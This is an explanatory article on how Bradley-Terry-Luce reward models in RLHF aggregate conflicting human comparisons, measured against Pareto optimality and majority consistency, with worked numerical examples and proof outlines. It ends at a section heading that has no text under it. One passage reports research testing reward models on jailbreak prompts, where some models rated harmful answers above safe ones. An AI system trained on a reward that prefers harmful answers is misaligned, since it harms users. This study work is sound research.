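# Bradley-Terry-Luce preference models and the aggregation of human feedback: Pareto optimality and majority consistency

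## How does a Bradley-Terry-Luce model turn people's comparisons into one ranking?

A Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model is a statistical model of pairwise comparisons that gives each item a number and makes the chance that one item beats another depend on the gap between their numbers. Statisticians first used such models for contests and taste tests, and developers of large language models now use them to turn human judgements about text into a training signal. The people who supply those judgements often disagree, but the model gives each item only one number, so fitting it combines their conflicting judgements into a single ranking. Social choice theory, which studies mathematically how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, provides criteria for whether a way of combining them is reasonable. Two of the most basic are Pareto optimality, which concerns pairs on which everybody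 agrees, and pairwise majority consistency, which concerns rankings that a majority supports on every pair.

Ernst Zermelo used the formula in 1929 to rate chess players from tournament results. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's results in 1952. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce gave the model a foundation in the theory of individual choice, which is why it also bears his name.

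### The training pipeline

BTL models entered language modelling through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of continuing text. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to produce answers with higher scores.

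In the second step, an annotator typically sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Some projects collect more comparisons per prompt. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, which gives 36 pairs for nine responses. According to the online edition of Lambert's book, collecting preference data can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data (RLHF Book).

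All the comparisons then go into one pool. Each entry contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The standard loss does not depend on which annotator made the choice, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable.

The third step magnifies the reward differences that the second produces. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If the optimisation succeeds completely, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r), where r is its reward and β, which the developers set, controls how strongly the reward counts. A reward advantage of 1 then multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 148 at β = 5. If the reward model puts a pair in the wrong order, even by a small margin, the error can therefore affect the finished policy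 considerably.

### From one choice to a loss

Write r(a) and r(b) for the rewards of two responses. The BTL model sets

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Dividing top and bottom by e^r(a) gives 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

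Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood: they look for the rewards under which the choices in the pool would have been most probable. The probability of the whole pool is the product of one such fraction per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns maximising into minimising. Each comparison in which an annotator preferred a to b then contributes

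ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

to the total. This is the binary cross-entropy loss.

Suppose the current rewards are r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1. The model puts the chance that a wins at 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. If the annotator picks a, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.31. If the annotator picks b, the loss is ln(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. The steepness of the loss determines how far training moves the two rewards, and it equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome: 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Training therefore moves the rewards more when the annotator makes the choice the model rated less likely. One gradient step of size 1 after a vote for a would raise r(a) to 2.27 and lower r(b) to 0.73, which would raise the predicted chance that a wins to 82%.

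Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same likelihood. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) rearrange the formula for the ideal policy to give the reward of a response. It equals (1/β) times the logarithm of the response's new probability over its old one, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The common term cancels because the BTL probability depends only on the gap between two rewards. This leaves the cross-entropy loss above, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that DPO inherits the aggregation problem of BTL reward learning, since it also lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

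### How widely developers use it in 2026

In early 2023, post-training mostly meant training on human preferences, which is now only one part of it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists three current sources of reward: trained reward models, which generally assume the BTL form; fixed rules that check a final answer or its format; and language models that act as judges. Training with rule-based rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RLHF Book reports that reinforcement learning uses a growing share of the computing power for frontier models.

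*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards work for mathematics and code whose results are easy to check, but do not extend to tasks that are hard to check, where people tend to disagree about what makes a good answer. Developers therefore combine verifiable rewards with preference reward models. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made verifiable rewards famous, used both.

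The BTL model remains the default in preference tuning. The RLHF Book (August 2026 text) says that most preference tuning relies on it and that language-model judges tend to trail dedicated models on reward-model benchmarks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the BTL design the standard architecture, in sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) likewise calls the pairwise loss the standard recipe, with labels from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both. Using a language model's labels changes the source of the preferences but not how the BTL model is fitted.

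The companies behind the leading models no longer publish their full training procedures, so all of these statements are based on open research and published recipes. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of the reward in the newest closed models comes from a BTL fit.

### Why the fit is a voting rule

From here on a *voter* is a person whose preferences go into the pool, and a *candidate* is a prompt-response pair that voters compare.

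If seven of ten voters choose candidate a and three choose candidate b, the total loss is smallest when the gap r(a) − r(b) equals ln(7/3), about 0.85, because the model then predicts a 70% chance that a voter chooses a. The same votes, and therefore the same reward model, could arise in two quite different ways. All ten voters may be trying to judge the same quality, with each getting it wrong three times in ten. The fit is then an estimate that more data would improve. Or seven voters may firmly prefer a and three firmly prefer b because they want different things, in which case the fit records the result of a vote that a won.

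With three candidates, voters who disagree can produce comparisons that no true reward could explain. Suppose seven voters rank a over b over c, and the other three rank c over b over a. Seven in ten then prefer the first candidate to the second in each of the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c). No three rewards can reproduce this. A 70% chance requires a reward gap of 0.85, and if a lies 0.85 above b and b lies 0.85 above c, then a lies 1.69 above c, which implies an 84% chance rather than 70%. The loss is smallest with two equal gaps of about 0.58, where the model predicts 64% for (a, b) and (b, c) and 76% for (a, c). The fit combines ten people's opinions by a formula and ranks a over b over c, but there is no true reward behind these votes for it to recover.

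Any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking is a voting rule, which is why An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe RLHF as implicit voting. BTL fitting is one of the *loss-based rules*, which pick the reward that minimises a total penalty for disagreeing with voters on pairs. Other rules in this family replace the cross-entropy loss with a different penalty. If each candidate's reward can be any number and the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, BTL fitting gives the same order as the eighteenth-century Borda count, which scores a candidate by how many others it beats on each ballot.

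### The axioms

Social choice theorists study voting rules by stating properties that a good rule should have, called axioms, and proving which rules have them. Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) made this method prominent. Ge, Halpern and colleagues applied it to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They argue that maximum likelihood suits voters who make noisy estimates of a common truth, and that axioms may suit voters whose values differ. The axioms are precise, but not everyone accepts them as the right test of a reward model.

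The input is a *profile*, the list of all voters' rankings. Each voter in it has a *complete ranking*, an order of all the candidates, from which that voter's answer on every pair follows. As an example, take five voters:

- three voters rank a over b over c;
- two voters rank b over c over a.

The *pairwise tally* gives the share of voters on each side of each pair. Here, 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 100% prefer b to c. When every voter answers every pair, the BTL loss depends on the profile only through this tally. The loss uses the size of each share, unlike rules that use only which side won.

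*Pareto optimality* (PO) requires that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the output ranks them in that order. In the example, b must rank above c, but a can go anywhere. This is a weak requirement. Ge and colleagues note that every standard voting method meets it in the classical setting, where a rule may output any ranking.

*Pairwise majority consistency* (PMC) requires the output to be the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can produce it. In the example, majorities favour a over b, a over c and b over c, so the output must rank a first, b second and c third. PMC is a stronger requirement than PO, and even in the classical setting only some of the standard methods meet it.

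*Majority consistency* requires that if more than half of the voters rank a candidate first, the output ranks that candidate first too. Three of the five voters rank *a* first, so the output must also rank *a* first.

PMC imposes no requirement when no ranking agrees with all the majorities. For example, if three voters rank the candidates a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. These majorities form a *Condorcet cycle* even though each voter is consistent, so any ranking must contradict at least one majority. On this profile the BTL loss is smallest when all three rewards are equal, so the order depends on the tie-breaking rule. If all three voters also rank a fourth candidate, d, first, the cycle below it remains and PMC still imposes no requirement, but PO and majority consistency both require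 d to come first.

### Features and feasible rankings

In the examples so far, each candidate's reward could be any number, a set-up called *free rewards*. A working reward model has to score text that no voter has seen, so it cannot store a separate number for every possible response and instead computes the reward from features of the text.

The simplest version is a *linear reward model*. Each candidate is described by a *feature vector*, a list of numbers, and the model has a parameter vector θ of the same length. The reward is their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. This is close to actual practice. According to the RLHF Book, developers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer, or head, that turns the model's internal representation at the last token of the response into a score. If they train only the head, the representation is the feature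 vector and the reward is exactly linear in it. Often they train the language model too, which changes the features. Halpern and colleagues therefore advise treating the linear model as a convenient special case.

A linear reward model can produce only some rankings. Suppose three responses differ only in how many caveats they contain, with zero in the first, one in the second and two in the third. If the number of caveats is the only feature, θ is a single number and the rewards are 0, θ and 2θ. When θ is positive, the response with two caveats ranks first and the one with none ranks last. When θ is negative, the order reverses, and when θ is zero, all three tie. No value of θ puts the response with one caveat alone in first or last place, so only two of the six possible rankings are *feasible*, meaning that some linear reward model on the given features produces them without ties.

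PMC applies only when the ranking that agrees with all the majorities is feasible, because otherwise no rule could output it. PO has no such condition. If every voter liked the response with one caveat best, PO would require a ranking that no θ can produce, so every rule would violate PO, however it counted votes. Ge and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each voter's own ranking is feasible. Any single voter's ranking respects every unanimous preference, so at least one feasible ranking always satisfies PO, and a rule that violates PO could have output that ranking instead.

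More features make more rankings feasible. If the three responses have a second feature and no longer lie on one straight line, all six rankings are feasible. But for a fixed number of features d, the number of feasible rankings of m candidates grows no faster than a power of m, with an exponent proportional to d, while the total number of rankings is m factorial. For example, ten candidates on a line have 3,628,800 possible rankings, of which two are feasible.

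## Are the axioms met when every response can receive any reward?

When every response can receive any reward, fitting a Bradley-Terry-Luce model satisfies Pareto optimality, provided the comparisons cover the pairs evenly, but it does not satisfy pairwise majority consistency. Every ranking is feasible in this setting, so the features do not affect either result. Both results follow from an equation that the fitted rewards must satisfy.

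### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Suppose every voter answers every pair, and let p(a, c) be the share of voters who prefer a to c. Write σ for the logistic function, so that the model's chance of a beating c is σ(r(a) − r(c)). As r(a) rises, the cross-entropy loss on this pair, averaged over the voters, changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c), the predicted share minus the observed share. With free rewards, r(a) affects the pairs that contain a and no others. At the minimum the rates for those pairs must add up to zero, which gives

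Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all candidates c other than a. For each candidate, the wins that the model predicts equal the wins in the data. The fit can miss on every single pair as long as the misses cancel for each candidate.

The right-hand side is a's Borda count divided by the number of voters. Adding ½, which equals σ(r(a) − r(a)), to both sides turns the left-hand side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all candidates c, including a. The function f is the same for every candidate and strictly increasing, so a has a higher reward than b exactly when a has a higher Borda count than b.

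Halpern and colleagues give this short proof and trace the equation to Zermelo. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restate the result for RLHF.

The proof needs even coverage, because otherwise each term has its own weight and f differs between candidates. Uneven coverage does no harm, however, if developers draw the two candidates for each comparison independently from a pool in which some appear more often than others. The fit then ranks candidates by their chance of beating a random draw from that pool.

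### Unanimous preferences

If every voter ranks a above b, then on every ballot a beats b and everything that b beats. The Borda count of a therefore exceeds that of b by at least the number of voters, and r(a) exceeds r(b). PO holds. (With a linear reward model the separate equation for each candidate disappears, and this guarantee goes with it.)

Real comparison data are less complete than that. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, allowed any number of comparisons on each pair, including none. They covered BTL and other models in which the probability that a beats b is a suitable increasing function of the difference between their rewards. One of these is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution where BTL uses the logistic function.

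Such a pool contains no rankings, so PO needs to be restated. An obvious version would forbid putting a below b whenever a won every comparison between the two. Noothigattu and colleagues reject it with an example in which a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once. The rule would force all three rewards to be equal, ignoring the 100 votes for a over b. BTL fitting puts a about 4.7 above b, with c halfway between them, which contradicts both of the single votes.

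Their own condition on the data has two parts:

- a beats b more often than b beats a;
- for every other candidate x, a beats x more often than b does, and x beats a less often than it beats b.

When both parts hold, the fit cannot put a below b. If the best fit gave a the lower reward, swapping the two rewards would give higher probabilities to the outcomes that are more frequent in the data. This would raise the likelihood, which is impossible for the best fit. Taken literally, the condition excludes some pairs that voters rank unanimously, since a and b have equal records against x when no voter places x between them. The same argument works for these pairs, because a's lead in the direct comparison is enough to raise the likelihood.

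Unanimity among the voters does not guarantee the condition, though, if developers leave pairs out. Take four voters and four candidates:

- two voters rank x over a over b over y;
- one ranks a over b over y over x;
- one ranks y over x over a over b.

Suppose four voters all put a above b, but the developers ask only about (a, x), (x, y) and (b, y). Candidate a beats x for one voter in four, x and y tie, and b beats y for three voters in four. These pairs form a chain, so rewards that can take any value can match every share exactly. The rewards for x and y are equal, a's is 1.10 lower and b's is 1.10 higher. The model therefore ranks b over a, although every voter prefers a. Asking about a and b directly, and about each of them against the same opponents equally often, would have prevented this.

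### When no finite optimum exists

If every voter ranks candidate d first, the loss keeps falling as r(d) grows, so no finite reward minimises it. A finite optimum exists exactly when, for every split of the candidates into two groups, some candidate in the first group beats some candidate in the second at least once. Lester Ford found this condition in 1957, and *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) extended it to a wider class of models. The condition can hold even when voters are unanimous on one pair. If b always beats c, but c sometimes beats a and a sometimes beats b, then raising r(b) far above r(c) would make at least one of those other results very improbable.

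When no rewards minimize the loss, Ge and colleagues accept any ranking produced by rewards whose loss is arbitrarily close to its infimum. If every pair is compared, the candidates split into groups whose rewards move further apart as the loss approaches the infimum. Every voter prefers the candidates in a higher group to those in a lower one, so PO still holds. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards, which gives the loss exactly one minimum. The penalty adds λ·t to the function f, which still increases, so the Borda order holds for every positive λ.

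### How a majority loses

Of the five voters from earlier, three rank a over b over c and two rank b over c over a, so PMC and majority consistency both require a to come first. Across the ballots, a beats b three times and c three times, for 6 wins. b beats a twice and c five times, for 7 wins, while c has only 2 wins, both against a. The fitted order follows these win counts, so it must be b, a, c. With r(c) set to 0, solving the equations gives r(a) ≈ 1.24 and r(b) ≈ 1.55.

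| Pair | Voters who agree | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

PMC and majority consistency both fail, even though every voter gives a complete ranking and there is no noise. The reward gap between b and a is only about 0.31, but at β = 5 a fully optimised policy multiplies the odds of b against a by about 4.6.

The unanimous vote for b over c raises b's reward, and because b has the same reward in every comparison, this also raises b relative to a. The best fit with a and b level gives each a reward of 1.39 and has a total loss of 8.47 over the five voters. Any fit that puts a above b has a higher loss. Moving from the level fit to the optimum adds 0.21 to the loss on (a, b) but removes 0.14 from the loss on (a, c) and 0.15 from the loss on (b, c), for a total of 8.39.

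A candidate ranked first by a much larger majority can lose in the same way. Suppose a share s of the voters rank a first and b second, while the rest rank b first and a last. With m candidates, b has the higher Borda count whenever s is below 1 − 1/m. This threshold is two thirds with three candidates and 90% with ten. Above it, a comes first however the other voters rank the candidates.

The result also depends on which responses developers include. If comparisons are drawn at random and c makes up less than a fifth of the pool, the reward model fitted to the same five voters ranks a first. Adding enough paraphrases of c to push its share above a fifth puts b first, although the voters' preferences have not changed. Halpern and colleagues report a general proof that BTL fitting is not robust to near-duplicates, which are common in generated text.

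### Does the failure need uneven data?

Noothigattu and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that PMC fails with free rewards. In their example, a beats b by 3 to 2 and c by 3 to 2, while b beats c by 10 to 1. The BTL fit sets r(a) = 0, r(b) ≈ 0.32 and r(c) ≈ −1.26, so b ranks first. They also proved that PMC fails for every model in a broad class that includes Thurstone-Mosteller.

The proof starts from a set of comparisons in which a ties with b and with c, five wins each way, while b beats c by 100 to 1. By symmetry, the best fit puts a's reward exactly halfway between those of b and c, so b's reward is strictly higher than a's. If a then gets slightly more support against both b and c, the majority ranking becomes a, b, c. But the fitted rewards change continuously with the data, so b still has the highest reward if the added support is small enough.

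Ge and colleagues say these results depend strongly on varying the number of comparisons from pair to pair. The published example and proof do use unequal numbers. In the example, two pairs are compared five times each, and the third, which has the most lopsided result, is compared eleven times. But BTL can still fail when every pair is compared equally often. If the shares in the example stay the same, b still has the higher Borda count, because it wins 40% against a and 91% against c, while a wins 60% against each of its opponents. The symmetry argument also works with equal numbers. Unequal numbers can, however, make a failure more or less likely in a given pool.

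Noothigattu and colleagues also estimated how often BTL fitting breaks PMC when three candidates have the majority ranking a, b, c. They drew the three majority shares uniformly between 50% and 100% and found failures in 16.6% of cases. This agrees with the Borda count, which fails in exactly one in six cases when every pair is compared equally often. Real voters do not produce uniformly random shares, so the figure measures the proportion of possible tallies that break PMC, not how often failures occur in practice.

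### What one more vote does

Two further axioms from the same paper help explain how the fit behaves. One is *monotonicity*, which requires that if the pool gains comparisons in which b beats c, b does not lose ground against any candidate and c does not gain ground against any. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that BTL and Thurstone-Mosteller both satisfy it, and they regard this as their main result. They see it as an incentive to take part, since a voter's answer on a pair can only move the two candidates in the direction the voter wants.

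The same property can hurt voters who care most about a third candidate, a, because an honest vote for b over c also raises b relative to a. In the five-voter profile, if two of the three voters who like a best claimed to prefer c to b, b's wins would drop from 7 to 5, and a would come first with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this weakness, long known in the Borda count, and conclude that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

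*Separability* requires that if the fits to two separate pools of data both rank a above c, the fit to the combined pool does too. Here it does matter how often each pair is compared. In the first pool of the paper's counterexample, a beats c by 6 to 4 and c beats b by 100 to 1. In the second, a again beats c by 6 to 4, but b beats a by 100 to 1. Each pool alone puts a above c, but the merged data contain overwhelming votes for c over b and for b over a, so the fit puts c on top and a at the bottom. If every pair appears equally often within each pool, BTL fitting cannot fail in this way, because Borda counts from the two pools add up. The Thurstone-Mosteller model still can, and did so in about 1.5% of the simulated pairs of pools with three candidates.

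### Hidden context and average benefit

Differences between voters are one case of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. Other cases are a rater's momentary mistakes and a change in the labelling instructions partway through a project. In their model, response a has value u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The reward model is fitted only to how often a is preferred to other responses as z varies, so when every response can receive any reward, it averages over all hidden context by Borda count.

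Ranking responses by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average utility if z merely adds random error, drawn independently and from the same distribution for each response. The orders can differ when z stands for people with different needs. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly high-income customers, who would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving the grant out saves most users a small inconvenience but deprives a minority of information about how to pay for college. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, but leaving it out has the higher Borda count.

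An identity in the paper shows where the strength of feeling goes. The Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, as that person ranks them, and then averages the percentiles. A response that someone needs desperately and one that the same person likes slightly better than the rest can have the same percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not treat this as purely a defect, since a rule that follows the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. (Whether the Borda count is a good rule for reward models is a separate dispute.)

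The paper proves that BTL fitting can fail to recover the order of average utilities even when the majority agrees with that order on every pair. The five-voter profile can serve as an example. Suppose the three voters who rank a first value a, b and c at 10, 1 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, and the majority agrees with them on every pair, but BTL fitting puts b first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no deterministic method, BTL or otherwise, can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

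One test of the theory used an artificial problem with responses numbered from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 has a utility equal to its number. Above 0.8, a hidden coin flip determines whether the utility is twice the number or zero. The response at 0.9 has a higher average utility than the one at 0.79 but a lower Borda count, about 0.50 compared with 0.89 when expressed as a share. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count.

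A second experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. The researchers then trained models that output a range of possible rewards for each response, a method they call distributional preference learning. Scoring each response by a value near the bottom of its range cut the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

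The artificial problem tests the Borda result more closely than the Anthropic data do. In the Anthropic data, raters applied only one of the two standards to each comparison, so coverage was uneven. The reward models were also language models that had to generalise across prompts, so they could not assign each response's reward freely. The jailbreak figures still show that pooling conflicting standards into one reward can have practical consequences, whichever voting rule the pooled fit most resembles.

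## Why can a linear reward model overrule a unanimous preference?

A linear reward model has one parameter per feature, so it usually cannot change one response's reward without changing others. Parameters that put two similar responses in the right order may fit the comparisons between very different responses less well. BTL fitting minimises the total loss, so it can leave the similar pair in the wrong order even when every voter agrees on the right one. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen with the cross-entropy loss and with a wide class of other losses.

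### Four responses and three voters

A small example is enough to produce the failure. Two features describe each response, and the pool holds four candidates: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and c' = (−0.01, 0.005). The features of c' are almost those of c, as they might be if c' were a light edit of c. There are three voters:

- two voters have the parameter vector (1, 4) and rank a over b over c' over c;
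- one voter has the parameter vector (−1, 0) and ranks c' over c over b over a.

On five of the six pairs the vote is two to one. The exception is c' against c, where all three voters prefer c'.

The BTL loss is smallest at θ ≈ (0.337, 0.195). In the table, a candidate's wins are the number of other candidates it beats, averaged over the voters.

| Candidate | Fitted reward | Observed wins | Predicted wins |
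|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.87 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| b | 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| c' | −0.0024 | 1.67 | 1.16 |
| c | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The fitted order is a, b, c, c'. It violates Pareto optimality because all three voters prefer c' to c. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three voters submitted the ranking a, b, c', c, which is feasible since the vector (1, 4) produces it. The fitted order does satisfy majority consistency, because it ranks a first, as do two of the voters.

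Free rewards fitted to the same votes would be 1.51 for a, 1.14 for both b and c', and 0 for c. There c' lies far above c, as PO requires. (The tie between b and c' still leaves PMC at the mercy of the tie-breaking rule.)

The two fits differ because they satisfy different equations. With free rewards, each candidate's predicted wins equal its observed wins. A linear model has only one equation per feature, which requires the candidates' prediction errors (predicted minus observed wins), weighted by their values on that feature, to sum to zero. In the table, the linear model predicts half a win too few for c' and half a win too many for c. Free rewards would rule out both errors. In the linear model they nearly cancel because c and c' have nearly the same features, and errors of about a hundredth of a win for a and b cancel the remainder.

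Whether c or c' ranks higher then depends only on the direction of θ. With θ = (θ₁, θ₂), the reward of c' minus the reward of c is −0.01θ₁ + 0.005θ₂, which is positive only if θ₂ is more than twice θ₁. The comparisons that involve a and b largely fix this direction, but they contain no information about how much the two majority voters care about the second feature. A voter with the vector (1, 0) would answer all of them exactly as a voter with (1, 4) does. These voters would disagree only about c and c', a pair that has little influence on the fit.

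Any sum of the voters' vectors with positive weights would give c' a higher reward than c, because every voter does. But the fitted vector equals 0.049 times (1, 4) minus 0.288 times (−1, 0), so the minority voter's vector has a negative weight. This makes sense on the long comparisons, where the minority voter always opposes the majority. It produces the wrong ranking of c' and c because all voters agree on that comparison.

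The best parameters that do not put c' below c raise the loss per voter from 3.904 to 3.908, or about 0.1%. BTL fitting cannot treat a unanimous pair as a constraint, so even this small increase rules those parameters out.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) suggest a concrete reading of such examples, in which the voters are written principles that each compare responses by one standard. Suppose the vector (1, 4) measures helpfulness, which counts double, and (−1, 0) measures harmlessness. Then c' is an edit of c that is slightly more helpful and slightly less harmful, yet the reward model scores it lower.

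Under BTL, this failure can't occur with fewer candidates. If three candidates don't lie on one line, two features can produce any reward differences between them, so the linear fit matches the unrestricted one, and PO holds when the comparisons cover all pairs evenly. If the three do lie on a line, only two rankings are feasible, one the reverse of the other, so voters who agree on one pair agree on all of them. The first argument extends to more features. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, state that a linear reward can produce every ranking if the candidates outnumber the features by at most one and the feature vectors are in general position. They add that in practice the candidates far outnumber the features.

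### What the theorem covers

Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues extends the failure from cross-entropy to other losses. For each vote, let x be the reward of the rejected candidate minus the reward of the chosen one, and let ℓ(x) be the penalty. A positive x means that the model disagrees with the voter. The theorem makes two demands on ℓ:

- some value of x has a lower penalty than x = 0, so a tie is never the best possible result for a vote;
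- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

A loss is convex if its slope never falls as x grows, and strictly convex if its slope always rises.

Cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^x), meets both conditions. So do the exponential loss, e^x, and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 + x), which is zero once the chosen candidate leads by at least 1. A strictly convex loss can meet them even if it rises again when the lead becomes too large, as (1 + x)² does.

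The loss max(0, x), which penalises only pairs in the wrong order, does not meet the first demand. Setting every parameter to zero makes all candidates tie and reduces this loss to zero, so any ranking counts as optimal. The theorem also excludes non-convex losses, such as a count of the pairs in the wrong order. Ge and colleagues concentrate on convex losses because these are easy to optimise in practice. In their conference slides, they state more loosely that all "reasonable" loss-based methods fail both axioms.

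According to the theorem, every loss in the class yields a rule that violates both PO and PMC for some set of candidates and some profile of feasible rankings. A developer's actual features and annotators might never produce such a profile, and the proof doesn't show how often they do, so that has to be measured. But replacing cross-entropy with another loss in this class cannot guarantee that a linear reward model satisfies PO on all data.

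### How the proof works

The proof starts with three candidates on which voters disagree completely, adds a near-copy of each, and shows that the copies barely change the fit.

**The core.** Take a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0) again. A share p of the voters, more than half, ranks a over b over c, and the others rank c over b over a. On each of the three pairs, then, the vote is p against 1 − p. If a gap of x separates the majority's preferred candidate from the other, the average penalty is

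g(x) = p·ℓ(−x) + (1 − p)·ℓ(x).

Since c has a reward of zero for every θ, the total loss is g(r(a) − r(b)) + g(r(a)) + g(r(b)). Setting θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a) gives a and b any two rewards we choose, so the linear model imposes no restriction so far.

Convexity now settles where b goes. The gap from a to b and the gap from b to c add up to r(a), and for a convex g, equal gaps make the sum of the two penalties as small as it can be. Placing b halfway between a and c is therefore always optimal. With cross-entropy it is the only optimum, which makes θ₂ exactly zero. If t is the common gap, θ = (t, 0), and t solves

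σ(t) + σ(2t) = 2p.

For p = 2/3, the solution is t ≈ 0.468. The model predicts that a beats b 61% of the time and c 72% of the time, but a received 67% of the votes against each. Any p strictly between 1/2 and 1 gives a positive t, so the fitted vector points along the first feature and gives the second no weight.

Other losses may have several optima, so the general proof has to cover all of them. Ge and colleagues look for a reward level w and a share p such that g is rising just above w, but the total loss at w still falls as a's reward grows, as long as b stays halfway between a and c. In every optimum, a's reward is then above w, because the loss is still falling there. b's reward is at most w, because if both were above w, lowering them together would leave the gap between a and b unchanged and reduce the penalties against c.

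For cross-entropy with p = 2/3, w = 0.8 has both properties, and the fitted rewards of 0.94 and 0.47 lie on either side of it. The hinge loss needs a larger majority. With p = 3/4, w = 1 has both properties, and the fitted rewards are 2 for a and 1 for b, so θ = (1, 0). In general, the argument gives a positive lower bound on θ₁ (A₃ in the paper) and an upper bound on θ₂ (A₄).

**The near-copies.** Three further candidates sit close to the originals, at distances controlled by a small positive number ε:

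- a' = a + (−ε, 0);
- b' = b + (−ε, 0);
- c' = c + (−ε, δε), where δ is a positive number less than one.

The majority ranks a, a', b, b', c', c. The minority ranks c', c, b', b, a', a. Both groups rank c' above c, and they disagree about every other pair.

Suppose ε is zero, so that each copy has the same features as its original. Every comparison in the core then appears four times, because each candidate can be the original or the copy. The three comparisons between an original and its copy each contribute ℓ(0) regardless of θ, because the two rewards are equal. The total loss is four times the core loss plus 3ℓ(0), so the same parameters minimise both.

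(Copying all three candidates keeps this bookkeeping simple. As Hollender and Kraiczy point out, one copy is enough, which is how the example above manages with four candidates. Copying only c counts c's comparisons twice, and for cross-entropy this moves the core optimum from (0.468, 0) to about (0.356, 0.165). The direction still puts c' below c.)

When ε is positive, the reward of c' minus the reward of c is ε(−θ₁ + δθ₂), and its sign doesn't depend on the size of ε. If developers could hold θ at the core optimum, c' would rank below c for any δ small enough that δA₄ < A₃.

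Moving the copies away from the originals changes the loss and so shifts the optimum. The last step of the proof shows that a small enough move shifts it only slightly. The loss varies continuously with both θ and ε, and the optimal θ stays bounded. If θ became very large, the reward gap on (a, b) or on (b, c) would too, and the loss would become very large because voters disagree about both pairs. Berge's maximum theorem therefore implies that the set of optimal parameters cannot jump as ε moves away from zero. At ε = 0 every optimum lies strictly inside the region where −θ₁ + δθ₂ is negative, so for small positive ε every optimum still does.

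The rule then has to rank c above c', even though every voter prefers c' to c. The majority's ranking is feasible and has c' above c, so the output also violates PMC.

The remaining case is a strictly convex loss that is smallest at a positive x, where the rejected candidate has the higher reward. Such a loss fails both axioms with just one voter and two candidates, at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### A slip in the published proof

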